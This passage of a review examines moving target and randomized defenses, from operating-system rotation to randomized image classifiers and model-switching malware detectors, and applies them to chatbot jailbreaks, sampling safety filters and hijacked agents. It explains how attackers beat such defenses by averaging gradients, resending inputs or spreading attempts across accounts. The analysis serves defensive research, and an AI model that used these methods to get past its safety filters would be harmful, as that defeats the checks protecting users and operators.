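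*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) combined the two situations in a simulated game. The attacker still needed three successes in a row, but had to build the exploits during the game. Each exploit took about 25 rounds to build and could also work on other platforms, with a probability equal to the similarity score. The simulation kept 30 attack strategies at a time and improved them over 100 generations by copying, combining and altering the most successful ones.

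The fixed cycle of Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD was a better defense than random choice in games of 75 rounds. At 100 rounds the two were about even, and at 125 random choice was better. Each exploit takes 25 rounds to build, so after about 75 rounds the attacker could have three exploits and beat every platform in the cycle.

The attackers also adapted to the type of schedule. Against the fixed cycle, they worked most on the FreeBSD exploit, because FreeBSD was certain to come up every third round and the Linux exploits rarely worked on it. Against random choice, they neglected FreeBSD and waited for several Linux systems in a row. Winterrose and colleagues therefore advise defenders to watch the most unusual platform in a rotation especially closely. A predictable but diverse rotation is a good defense only for about as long as the attacker needs to break every system in it.

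### Every platform exposed and nothing repaired

The Lincoln results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the exploit reaches all the platforms at once, including idle ones, because designers of such systems make little effort to isolate them. The second is that nobody repairs a platform after an attack, so the application can move from one compromised machine to another. Carter and colleagues excluded repair because reinstalling an operating system takes a long time unless many spare machines are available, and they wanted to measure the effect of movement alone.

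Repairing platforms between uses stopped attackers who needed lasting control. Okhravi and colleagues ran a version in which the defender restored each inactive platform to a clean state before using it again, while the attacker relaunched the exploits every 20, 40 or 60 seconds on average. The attacker's success fell to zero for goals that required more than 60 seconds of control, the longest the application stayed on one platform, but shorter goals remained achievable.

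Running the application on three platforms at once, with the majority deciding the result, protected it less well than a single platform against an attacker whose goal took little time. If three of the five platforms are vulnerable, a random group of three has a vulnerable majority 70% of the time, while a single random platform is vulnerable 60% of the time.

Rotation did better in a practical test described in *Multiple OS rotational environment an implemented Moving Target Defense* (2014). A server rotated between operating systems while testers attacked it by hand and with standard scanning and attack tools. Attacks became less likely to succeed as the time between rotations got shorter. This is consistent with the Lincoln results if the testers had to identify the current system and break into it before it changed, since the Lincoln exploits were ready in advance and hit everything at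 once. *MTD-Playground* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of moving target defense and found that they measured success too inconsistently for a fair comparison.

### Settings that reduce security

Two mathematical models from Sandia also identify conditions under which movement is useless or harmful. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, consider a spy who wants to stay on a system undetected for a long time. The defender rotates between o configurations and resets the system at regular intervals, so the spy has to break in again and again. The chance that the operation succeeds is

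a = (1 − (1 − e)^o) × (1 − p)^i, with i = (c/h) × (o/2).

Here e is the chance that the spy has an exploit for any given configuration, p is the chance of detection at each break-in, and i is the number of break-ins needed. The operation lasts for time c, and the defender changes the system at intervals of h. Adding configurations raises the first factor, because the spy is more likely to be able to attack at least one of them, but it lowers the second because the spy must break in more often.

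Suppose the spy has an exploit for any given configuration with probability 10%, the defender detects 2% of break-ins, and the operation lasts 24 hours with a change every hour:

| Configurations | Chance that the operation succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 13.1% |
| 8 | 8.2% |
| 9 | 6.9% |
| 20 | 0.7% |

With these numbers, a defender who rotates among two to eight configurations is worse off than one who uses only one, and rotating among three helps the spy most. The defender needs more configurations to break even when operations are short, exploits are common, changes are slow or detection is poor.

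Anderson and Mitchell checked the formula against a second model of the same process, and the two agreed almost exactly. That rules out errors in the algebra but doesn't test the assumptions. The benefit of a large pool comes entirely from assuming that the number of break-ins grows in proportion to the number of configurations. If the defender could never detect a break-in, p would be zero and every added configuration would help the spy.

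The other Sandia model, presented in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015), is a game in which the defender has two moves. A "take" removes the attacker from the system, but the attacker remembers how to get back in. A "morph" also changes the system so that the attacker has to start learning again, and it usually costs more. The defender tries to make attacking unprofitable at the lowest cost.

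The value of a morph depends mainly on its extra cost and on how much the attacker has to relearn. In one worked example, a morph costs three times as much as a take. If a new attack needs 100 units of time on average and a repeat attack needs 10, the defender should use only morphs, one about every 43 units. If a new attack needs just 20, the defender should use only takes, one every 5.5 units. Jones and colleagues found many settings in which morphing added no value. The best strategy often switched abruptly from never morphing to morphing at every move. Replacing an AI model with one that has the same weaknesses would cost the operator as much as a morph but achieve no more than a take.

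### Coverage, unpredictability and timing

Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, set out three conditions that a moving defense has to meet. They divide what an attacker could target into a moving part D and a static part S, and state the conditions in terms of information:

- **Coverage:** The static part must reveal nothing about the moving part, I(D; S) = 0, and must not be enough for an attack by itself.
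- **Unpredictability:** The moving part must have many possible states, so its entropy H(D) must be large.
- **Timeliness:** If an attack takes time T, everything the attacker has learned up to now must reveal nothing about the state of the system T from now.

The Lincoln server has incomplete coverage because the same application, with the same flaws, runs on every platform, so an attack on the application itself could work on all of them. Static features can also reveal which configuration is active. According to *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026), an attacker may be able to identify the active configuration from response times, and the defender can prevent this by choosing configurations whose response times differ by at most a small amount ε.

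A random choice among five platforms provides at most 2.3 bits of entropy, which is very little. The fixed cycle provides none once the attacker knows its position, yet it was the best defense in Carter and colleagues' simulation. Hobson and colleagues allow for such cases by insisting that each condition makes sense only for a stated type of attacker. Protecting 80% of a system's data instead of 50% may not help if only a tenth of the data matters and that tenth is still exposed.

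They judged poor timing to be the greatest flaw in existing moving target defenses. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) cites the need for speed as one reason platform rotation is rare in practice. Systems often have to change within seconds to stay ahead of attackers. Human operators can't work that fast, but the paper argues that AI agents could.

### Which attacker a jailbreaker resembles

An attacker who wants one forbidden answer from a chatbot needs to succeed only once. Restoring a clean system worked well in the Lincoln tests, but it doesn't help here because the attacker already has the answer. Suppose a jailbreak works on one model in five. If the operator picks one of the five at random and keeps it, the jailbreak has a 20% chance of working, however many times the attacker sends it. If the operator picks a model at random for each request, the chance of at least one success is 20%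 after one try, 67% after five and 99% after twenty. Limiting the number of tries would therefore help more than adding models to the pool.

A user who wants thousands of answers, for example to train a rival model, gains a little from each success. In Carter and colleagues' terms, this attacker's payoff depends on the share of time that the system is vulnerable. Rotation among the same five models would make that share 20%. Picking one model blindly and keeping it would give the same share on average, but the system would then be vulnerable either all the time or never.

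Someone who hijacks an AI agent during a long task and has to keep it misbehaving through many steps is like the server attacker who needs lasting control. Switching to a model that resists the attack could interrupt it. However, the new model usually needs the record of the work so far, just as Talent carries an application's state to the next machine. If that record contains the attacker's instructions, each new model receives them, and the operator would have to remove them to benefit from the switch.

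Most jailbreakers resemble the attacker who needs only one success. Against that attacker, a larger pool made the Lincoln system less secure. That result assumes a working attack already exists. Rotation could still delay an attacker who has not yet found one, if the models' weaknesses differ enough.

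## Image classifiers with random components

The attackers in the Lincoln tests had working exploits from the start. But most people who attack AI models have to search for an input that works, and randomness might disrupt that search. Researchers have studied this mainly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Some compared random defenses with non-random versions of the same defenses.

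### Adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker slightly alters an image x to produce an image x′ that looks the same to a person but that the classifier puts in the wrong class. The altered image must lie within a small distance ε of x. A common limit lets the attacker change each color value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under attack. Most of the tests below use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

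Randomized defenses alter the image or the network at random each time the classifier runs. Some add noise to the image, to the network's weights or to its intermediate results. One design resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then adds randomly placed padding to bring it to 331. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units of the network. A randomized ensemble keeps several classifiers and picks one at random for each image, much as an operator might pick among several models or filters.

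### Obfuscated gradients

A white-box attacker can use the network's weights to compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score of the correct class would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker can then make the network misclassify the image by slightly changing many pixels, each in the direction that lowers that score.

A random component changes the slope at every step. An alteration that lowers the score under one draw of the noise may raise it under the next, so the search fails. The images that would fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker can no longer find them this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Randomness is one of three causes they identified. The others are operations with no usable slope and very long computations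 in which the slope becomes too large or too small to use.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" retested nine defenses that had been presented as robust against white-box attackers at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Adjusted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Against the random defenses, the attacks averaged the gradient over many draws, which largely cancels the noise. The tests met Kerckhoffs's standard because the attacker knew how each defense made its random choices but not which choices it would make.

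The designers of the random resizing defense had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. The retest reduced accuracy to 0% for both random resizing and pruning. Athalye and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which an attack counted only if the classifier got the altered image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0% with random resizing and below 10% with pruning. Most of the altered images therefore fooled the classifier under almost any random draw, which means the random variants had little diversity. By comparison, adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples and needs no randomness when the classifier runs, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

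Averaging did increase the computation the attacks needed. The attack on pruning computed ten gradients at each step instead of one. Athalye and colleagues don't count this as protection. They consider two defenses equally robust if the only difference is that an attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, see a limited benefit. White-box attacks beat all three of the random defenses they tested, but more randomness forced the attacker to take more steps or alter the image more. They suggest this could matter where an attacker has to produce adversarial examples in real time.

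But the attacker does this extra work on their own computer, where the operator can't see it. A white-box attacker can compute ten times as many gradients without sending any queries. By contrast, wrong guesses at memory addresses cause crashes that the operator can see.

### Resending the same image

An attacker has to average over the classifier's randomness to find an adversarial example that works reliably. An attacker who needs only one success can instead keep sending an unreliable one. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker in their model doesn't improve the image between tries and sees only the classifier's answers. The model fits cases where queries are cheap and low-risk and success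 is worth a lot.

Suppose a random classifier labels a particular image correctly with probability p on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that it is right N times in a row is

p × p × … × p = p^N.

For a classifier that blocks forbidden images, the following table gives the chance that it blocks the same image on every attempt.

| Attempts | Blocks 90% of the time | Blocks 99% of the time | Blocks 99.9% of the time |
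|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.004% | 37% |

An image that the random classifier blocks 99% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. The fixed version always gives the same answer for the same image, so repeating an attempt doesn't help. If an attacker tries 100 different images 100 times each, and each image has a 99% chance of being blocked, on average one will get past the fixed version and about 63 will get past the random one. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that samples its replies.

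Attempts are independent only if the classifier makes a fresh random draw for each one. An operator can remove the advantage of repeating by storing the first answer and returning it for later copies of the image, but this turns the defense into a fixed one. The formula also applies to one image at a time. If a classifier scores 99% on a test set because it always gets 99 images in 100 right and always gets the other one wrong, repeating an image doesn't help the attacker.

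Limiting attempts protects the random version well. With five attempts, the image in the example still fails to get through 95% of the time. The limit has to cover everyone who might send the image, because Lucas and colleagues include groups of attackers in their model, and twenty accounts with five attempts each make 100. The fixed version keeps its 99% chance of blocking the image only against an attacker who resends it unchanged. An attacker who alters the image after each failure can keep searching for one the fixed version gets wrong.

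Whether tests should count success by repetition is disputed. Sharad and colleagues forbid an attacker to submit a second adversarial version of the same original image, because they regard such success as trivial. That rule makes sense for measuring how well an attacker can construct adversarial examples, but repetition is a real threat to an operator who wants to keep even one forbidden answer from getting out.

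### Random and fixed versions of three defenses

Lucas and colleagues built fixed versions of three published defenses by using the same random numbers for every prediction, and attacked the fixed and original versions on CIFAR-10. They concluded that none of the three defenses got its protection from randomness.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. A fixed version, which reuses the same noise every time, had practically the same robust accuracy as the random one once the vote included about five copies. The original design uses 100. Lucas and colleagues therefore attribute the protection to the vote rather than the randomness. They also classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, divided them into groups and took a majority vote within each group. Against an attacker who sent the same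 image repeatedly, the random version did worse than the fixed one at every group size they tried, including 100.

The second defense adds noise to the image, then nudges it back toward a normal picture using an energy-based model, which scores how much an image resembles real ones. The random and fixed versions of this defense were almost equally hard to attack.

The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, then cleans the image with a diffusion model, the type of network that many image generators use. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and cycling through three matched the result with fresh noise.

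Most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning, since the fixed version kept about three-quarters of the robust accuracy. Randomness also helped, because fixing the noise raised the share of images that the classifier got wrong under attack from 12% to 33%. The versions with two or three patterns are predictable, but they still change between queries, so a repeated image can get a different answer. They are evidence that a small rotation can replace randomness, but only the version with one pattern is a strictly deterministic counterpart.

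The lost 21 points have two possible explanations. Fresh noise may make adversarial examples rarer, because an image has to fool the model under many different noise patterns. Or it may only make the gradient less useful to the attacker, in which case the 88% figure overstates the protection and a better-adapted attack would lower it. Both would produce the same scores, so the comparison can't show which is correct.

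Even if the 21-point advantage is real, repeated attempts could erase it. If every image had an 88% chance of a correct answer on each try, the random version's accuracy would fall to 68% after three attempts and to 60% after four, below the fixed version's 67%. If instead the same 12% of images failed every time, repetition would make no difference and the random version would keep its advantage.

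A defender could also fix the noise but keep it secret, as an operating system does with the memory layout it picks at random when a program starts. The attacker could then neither prepare for the noise nor get different noise by trying again. Lucas and colleagues leave for future work how much an attacker gains from knowing the fixed random numbers. But with smoothing, they found that an attacker who knew the noise did no better than one who didn't.

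### Why randomness makes defenses harder to test

Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness makes it harder for researchers to evaluate whether a defense works. Evaluators can quickly check whether a fixed classifier's gradient is smooth enough to follow, but randomness makes every gradient look rough, whether or not the defense has a weakness. It also interferes with black-box attacks, which evaluators use as a check because those attacks don't rely on the gradient. Evaluators then have to design a separate attack for each kind of randomness, which adds to the work of testing a deployed system. If they give up too early, they will pass a defense that may have a weakness.

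With a fixed classifier, an evaluator can instead search a small region around an image exhaustively to check whether the gradient-based attack missed any adversarial examples. Lucas and colleagues tried this on a non-random defense already known to obfuscate gradients, and found that the defense made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. They counted an image as vulnerable if any method found an adversarial example for it. On an undefended classifier, the gradient-based attack succeeded on 92% of the vulnerable images in one run and all of them in ten. On the defended classifier, it succeeded on 63% in one run and 86% in ten, while the exhaustive search succeeded on 95%.

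Cheaper tests can miss the problem. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones, and cautioned that the list might be incomplete. Designers of later defenses nevertheless treated the absence of all five as proof that their protection was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defense that shows none of the signs. It adds random noise to the network's weights, in amounts that the network learns during training. They trained two types of network on ImageNet pictures, with and without the noise, and measured accuracy under attack:

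| Network and largest change per color value | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, attack that averages over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

In every row, the noise seemed to help until the attack accounted for it, and then the defended network did worse than the undefended one. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defense also test a non-random version of it.

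### What random smoothing guarantees

The strongest argument for randomness is that randomized smoothing can come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the image below a certain size will alter the answer. A small change to an image only slightly changes which noisy copies the classifier is likely to receive. The vote can therefore shift only by a limited amount, and a class that leads by more than that will still win. The guarantee covers every attack within the size limit, including attacks not yet invented. None of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke offered such a guarantee.

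The guarantee depends on random noise, but the answer it protects is not random. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, write the smoothed classifier as

answer(x) = the class y with the highest P(h(x + η) = y),

where h is the original classifier and η is the noise. For any image, these probabilities are fixed numbers, so the ideal smoothed classifier always gives the same answer. Chance enters only because the operator can't calculate the probabilities exactly and has to estimate them from a sample.

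Suppose there are two classes and the classifier labels 60% of all possible noisy copies of an image correctly. A majority vote among five copies will be wrong 32% of the time, a vote among 100 about 2%, and a vote among 1,000 almost never. An attacker who resends this image 100 times to a classifier that uses 100 copies will probably get a wrong answer at least once. The operator can make wrong answers less likely by using more copies, or by giving no answer when the vote is close, as the original design allows. A safety filter could treat "no answer" as a refusal, but it would then refuse some harmless images.

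Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the noise voids the certificate if the attacker knows the noise patterns, because the attacker can then tailor the attack to those patterns and the sample no longer represents all possible noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) partly addresses this problem. It proves that if the designer draws enough noise patterns in advance and then fixes them, the resulting deterministic classifier will very probably perform about as well against attack as the random one. One reason it gives for preferring a deterministic classifier is that a system that makes critical decisions should always give the same input the same label.

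### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Game theory gives a different argument for randomness. In many games, any fixed strategy loses to an opponent who knows it, and a player does best by choosing at random with the right odds. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat defense as a game in which one player picks a classifier and the other alters the images. The attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, representing limits such as a cap on queries or the risk of detection. Pinot and colleagues prove that if neither side may randomize, the game has no equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change. The attacker pushes images just across the border between two classes, the defender does better by relabeling the strip where they land, and the attacker then has a reason to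 move them elsewhere. They also prove that for any single classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, show that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides may randomize.

In practice, Pinot and colleagues' mixture reached 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that such ensembles were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models under properly adapted tests. This doesn't refute the theorem, which establishes that a better mixture exists, not that current training methods find it.

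Gnecco Heredia and colleagues worked out exactly when mixing classifiers helps. Suppose classifiers A and B both recognize a picture, but one small change fools A, a different one fools B, and none fools both. If the operator uses only one classifier, an attacker who knows it can fool it. If the operator tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker must choose one change and succeeds half the time. This resembles matching pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin and one of them wins if the coins match.

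They define the matching penny gap of an image as the share of classifiers that an attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change can fool. Here it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Writing R for the error rate under attack, they prove that

R(mixture) = average R of the members − average gap.

If A has an error rate of 40% under attack and B has 50%, their average is 45%, so the mixture beats A alone only if the average gap exceeds 5 percentage points. With a gap of zero, the mixture can't beat its best member. The gap precisely measures diversity for an attacker who gets one try. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds the same effect where people change their own data to get a favorable decision. When they can't satisfy two classifiers at once, they have to choose one and fail half the time.

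Mixing loses its advantage if there are only two classes and the operator may combine the classifiers in other ways. Suppose the classes are "allowed" and "forbidden". An operator who runs both A and B can block an image if either one flags it, or only if both do. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' result for this case is

R(coin toss) = ½ R(either) + ½ R(both).

An average can't be lower than both of the numbers in it, so at least one of the fixed rules does at least as well as the coin toss. The paper proves that for every random classifier with two classes, there is likewise a fixed classifier that is at least as robust. The fixed classifier labels an image "forbidden" whenever the random one's probability of giving that answer exceeds a well-chosen threshold.

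A randomized ensemble runs only one of its classifiers, chosen at random, while a fixed combination has to run them all. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) describes this saving in computing as the main attraction of randomized ensembles. A randomized ensemble is also never less robust than its worst member, whereas a fixed combination can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag constructed an example in which averaging the scores of two classifiers was less robust than using either alone.

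With more than two classes, randomness can help even if the designer may choose any classifier at all. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, illustrate this with five equally likely images arranged in a ring, each from a different class. Each image is so close to its two neighbors that an attacker can turn either of the pair into the same altered image. A fixed classifier has to give that altered image one label, so it can protect at most one image in each neighboring pair. Let q₁ to q₅ be the chances that the classifier gets each image right under attack. The best defense maximizes

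(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅)/5,

where no two neighbors may add up to more than 1. For a fixed classifier every q is 0 or 1, so it can protect only two of the five and has an error rate of 3/5. A random classifier can set every q to 1/2 by choosing between the two possible labels with equal odds, which lowers the error rate to 1/2.

The advantage is only a tenth here, but the paper constructs other cases in which it comes close to a half. It also proves that the best random classifier can beat the best fixed one only when the conflicts between images form certain patterns, such as a ring of more than three. The theorems cover finite sets of points and don't establish how often real collections of photographs contain these patterns.

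All these results are error rates on a single attempt. In the ring, an attacker who sends the altered image twice beats the random classifier 3/4 of the time, while the fixed one fails on 3/5 of the images, so the random classifier has lost its advantage by the second attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge this difference from the work of Lucas and colleagues, and say they are interested in average performance over the long term. Both sets of results are correct, but only an attacker who needs a single success and can keep trying benefits from the mixing.

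### Noise in the output

Randomness has worked best against black-box attackers who need many measurements from the classifier. If a service reports a confidence score for each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores for two nearly identical images. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) adds random noise to the scores. The differences the attacker needs are tiny, so even a little noise can hide them, while a user who only wants the most likely class rarely notices.

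The noise can change which class comes out on top, and the risk is largest when the classifier is unsure. If the leading class is ahead of another by δ, and each figure gets independent noise with variance σ², the chance that they swap places is

Φ(−δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a variance of 0.01, a lead of 50 percentage points is practically safe, with a 0.02% chance of a swap, but a lead of 10 points fails 24% of the time. The formula that Khan and colleagues print divides by the variance where it should divide by the standard deviation, which makes small amounts of noise look more harmless than they are.

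On 100 ImageNet images, one query-based attack succeeded 100% of the time without noise, 73% with noise of variance 0.0001, 2% at 0.01 and 1% at 0.0576. Khan and colleagues report that noise of variance 0.0001 didn't affect accuracy on ordinary images, but this attack still usually worked at that level. A second attack failed at much lower noise levels, and did no better when the attacker doubled the number of steps and averaged up to 100 answers for each measurement.

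An attacker who has to send queries also needs many more of them to average out the noise. A simple estimate of the gradient takes two queries for each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image, or 6,144 in all, and averaging 100 answers to each query raises the total to 614,400. Practical attacks use shortcuts that need far fewer queries, but the noise still multiplies the number. Unlike the white-box attacker's extra computation, these queries reach the operator, who can charge for them, limit them or notice them. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness works against such attacks, and their advice is for defenses meant to withstand white-box attackers.

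The noise only disrupts an attacker's measurements of the classifier. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a white-box attacker got past it by averaging over a small number of samples. They say that black-box attacks are much harder, even without noise, when a service reports only the chosen class without its scores. The noise also doesn't stop transfer attacks, because an attacker who builds an adversarial example on a substitute classifier needs no measurements from the real one. Khan and colleagues conclude that stopping transfer attacks will require changes in how developers design and train the models.

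## Malware detectors that switch between models

Switching between classifiers might stop attacks prepared on a substitute model, if an input that fools one classifier usually fails on the next. Researchers have tested several such defenses on malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or benign.

Malware authors can probe detectors much as people probe a chatbot. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, cite a finding that many malware authors upload their programs to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep modifying them until the scanners stop flagging them. They see the result for every version and need only one to pass.

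The detectors in these studies convert each program to a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an Android app requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. Write O for the detector, with 1 for malware and 0 for harmless. An attacker who starts with a malicious program X needs a version X′ such that

O(X) = 1, O(X′) = 0, and X′ still does what X did.

The last condition makes a program harder to disguise than a photograph. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but a program either uses an operating system function or doesn't, and removing a function the program needs will break it.

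### Choosing a model for each query

The simplest design picks a model for each file at random, with equal odds. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls random choice a weak form of moving target defense when the pool has only three to six models and the attacker knows them all, because the only thing left secret is which model will be used.

Other designs use game theory to set the odds. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds after working out what that move means for them, as the survey *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019) explains. Here the operator sets the odds, and the attacker learns them and picks the best attack. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, applied this to image classifiers. The operator chooses the odds that maximize

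α × (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on ordinary images),

where α is the probability that an input comes from an attacker.

One test used three types of neural network trained to read handwritten digits, and an attack built for each. The table shows how often each attack made each network misread an image. The last two rows are derived from the first three.

| Network that answers | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
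|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Perceptron | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Random, equal odds | 72% | 75% | 59% |
| Random, odds of 27%, 6% and 67% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

When the operator chooses among the networks with equal odds, the attacker's best option is the attack on the perceptron, which succeeds 75% of the time. The odds in the last row make all three attacks equally effective and lower the attacker's success rate to 71%. If the operator used only one network, the attacker would succeed at least 88% of the time.

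Switching with equal odds can also be worse than not switching. After Sengupta and colleagues trained the networks on adversarial examples, the strongest network misclassified 20% of images under the attack that hurt it most. Switching with equal odds gave 23%, because it often selected weaker networks. The same results imply that odds of about 60 to 40 between two of the networks would have given 16%. (The paper's text reports about 24% for the optimized odds, but its payoff table fits that figure only for equal odds.) The strongest attack's rates come from just 20 images, so they are rough.

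Switching gained little on the original networks because attacks on one usually worked on the others too. Sengupta and colleagues measure this with what they call differential immunity. For each attack, they take its highest and lowest success rates across the pool and calculate

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1).

The pool's score is the smallest of these values. It is 1 if every attack fails completely on at least one network, and close to 0 if some powerful attack works equally well on all of them. The three digit networks scored 0.29, and a pool of six ImageNet networks scored 0.34. Sengupta and colleagues attributed the limits of their defense to this lack of diversity.

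Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, applied the approach to malware with a more varied pool of models, including neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and random forests, which are large groups of decision trees that vote. StratDef sets each model's odds of answering either with a game or by ranking the models. Giving every model equal odds did worst in their own tests. They write that using more models makes the defense harder to figure out but raises the chance that a vulnerable model will answer. Against the strongest attacker, the game-based version used at most 30% of the models available to it.

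### Replacing the models after a set number of queries

Morphence makes several variants of one base model and trains some of them on adversarial examples. The most confident variant answers each query. After a fixed number of queries, called the query budget, Morphence replaces the whole pool. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), which presents a later version, acknowledges that attacks usually transfer between variants of the same base model. The system relies on the adversarial training to counter this.

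DeepMTD takes a vote among variants of one model and treats an input as an attack if too few of them agree. It builds new variants when the system is idle.

### The first comparison

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared MTDeep, StratDef, Morphence and DeepMTD with one another and with three fixed detectors. One fixed detector was a single neural network trained on adversarial examples. The other two ran the same models as StratDef on every file and combined the answers, one by majority vote and the other by veto, which flagged a file if any model did. These two are close to deterministic counterparts of StratDef, since they use its models without the random choice.

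The tests used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. All four switching defenses classified more than 90% of ordinary files correctly. Rashid and Such then attacked them with about 230 malicious samples from each collection.

Neither of the two attackers knew that the detector switched models. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's verdicts and knew roughly what kind of features it examined. The gray-box attacker, representing someone with leaked information, also had the training data and the exact features, but not the models or their settings. Both attackers tried transfer attacks, which they prepared on substitute models, and query attacks, in which they adjusted a file in response to the detector's verdicts. The table gives average evasion rates, with the highest rate in parentheses.

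| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer | 56% (96%) | 50% (96%) | 13% (42%) |
| Black-box query | 72% (99%) | 90% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Gray-box query | 85% (99%) | 80% (100%) | 91% (94%) |

In gray-box transfer attacks, at least 55% of the altered files got past the switching defenses on DREBIN, and usually more than 80% did on AndroZoo. The attacker's substitute models often imitated the detector better when they were built from its verdicts than from its training data.

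The averages hide large differences between defenses.

| Defense | Which models answer | Result against the black-box attacker | Chance that a successful file works again |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratDef | One, at random | Transfer: under 1% on AndroZoo; query: about 20% on DREBIN | 53% to 100%, depending on the test |
| Morphence | The most confident | Transfer: about 1% on SLEIPNIR; query attacks still succeeded there | 100% |
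| MTDeep | One, by game theory | Poor throughout | 100% |
| DeepMTD | All, by vote | Poor throughout | 100% |
| Veto voting | All, fixed | Transfer: 0% on SLEIPNIR; query: about 20% on DREBIN | 100% |
| Majority voting | All, fixed | Little protection from query attacks | 100% |
| Single network | One, fixed | Little protection from query attacks | 100% |

MTDeep and DeepMTD did badly largely because they had stopped switching models. MTDeep's game always settled on a single model, and DeepMTD rarely had the idle time it needed to rebuild. Their results are therefore weak evidence about switching in general.

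StratDef's random choice among models protected better than a majority vote of the same models. Veto voting resisted attacks about as well as StratDef but flagged many more harmless files. In the earlier StratDef tests, veto voting wrongly flagged up to 25% of the harmless apps in DREBIN. StratDef's main advantage over veto voting, the best fixed combination, was therefore fewer false alarms. Morphence also raised more false alarms than most of the other defenses. Rashid and Such designed StratDef, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Their gray-box query attack got past both StratDef and Morphence at high rates.

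Attacks that fooled one model in a pool also fooled others in it. When an altered DREBIN file fooled StratDef in a transfer attack, it fooled it again 95% of the time on average, so nearly every random draw must have picked a model with the same weakness. On SLEIPNIR the figure was 53%, which still gives an attacker who can try twice a good chance of success.

All these rates apply to lists of features. Rashid and Such undid any changes known to break programs, but they didn't build and run the altered malware. Some of it might not have worked, in which case the rates overstate the danger.

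### Budgets and what outsiders can learn

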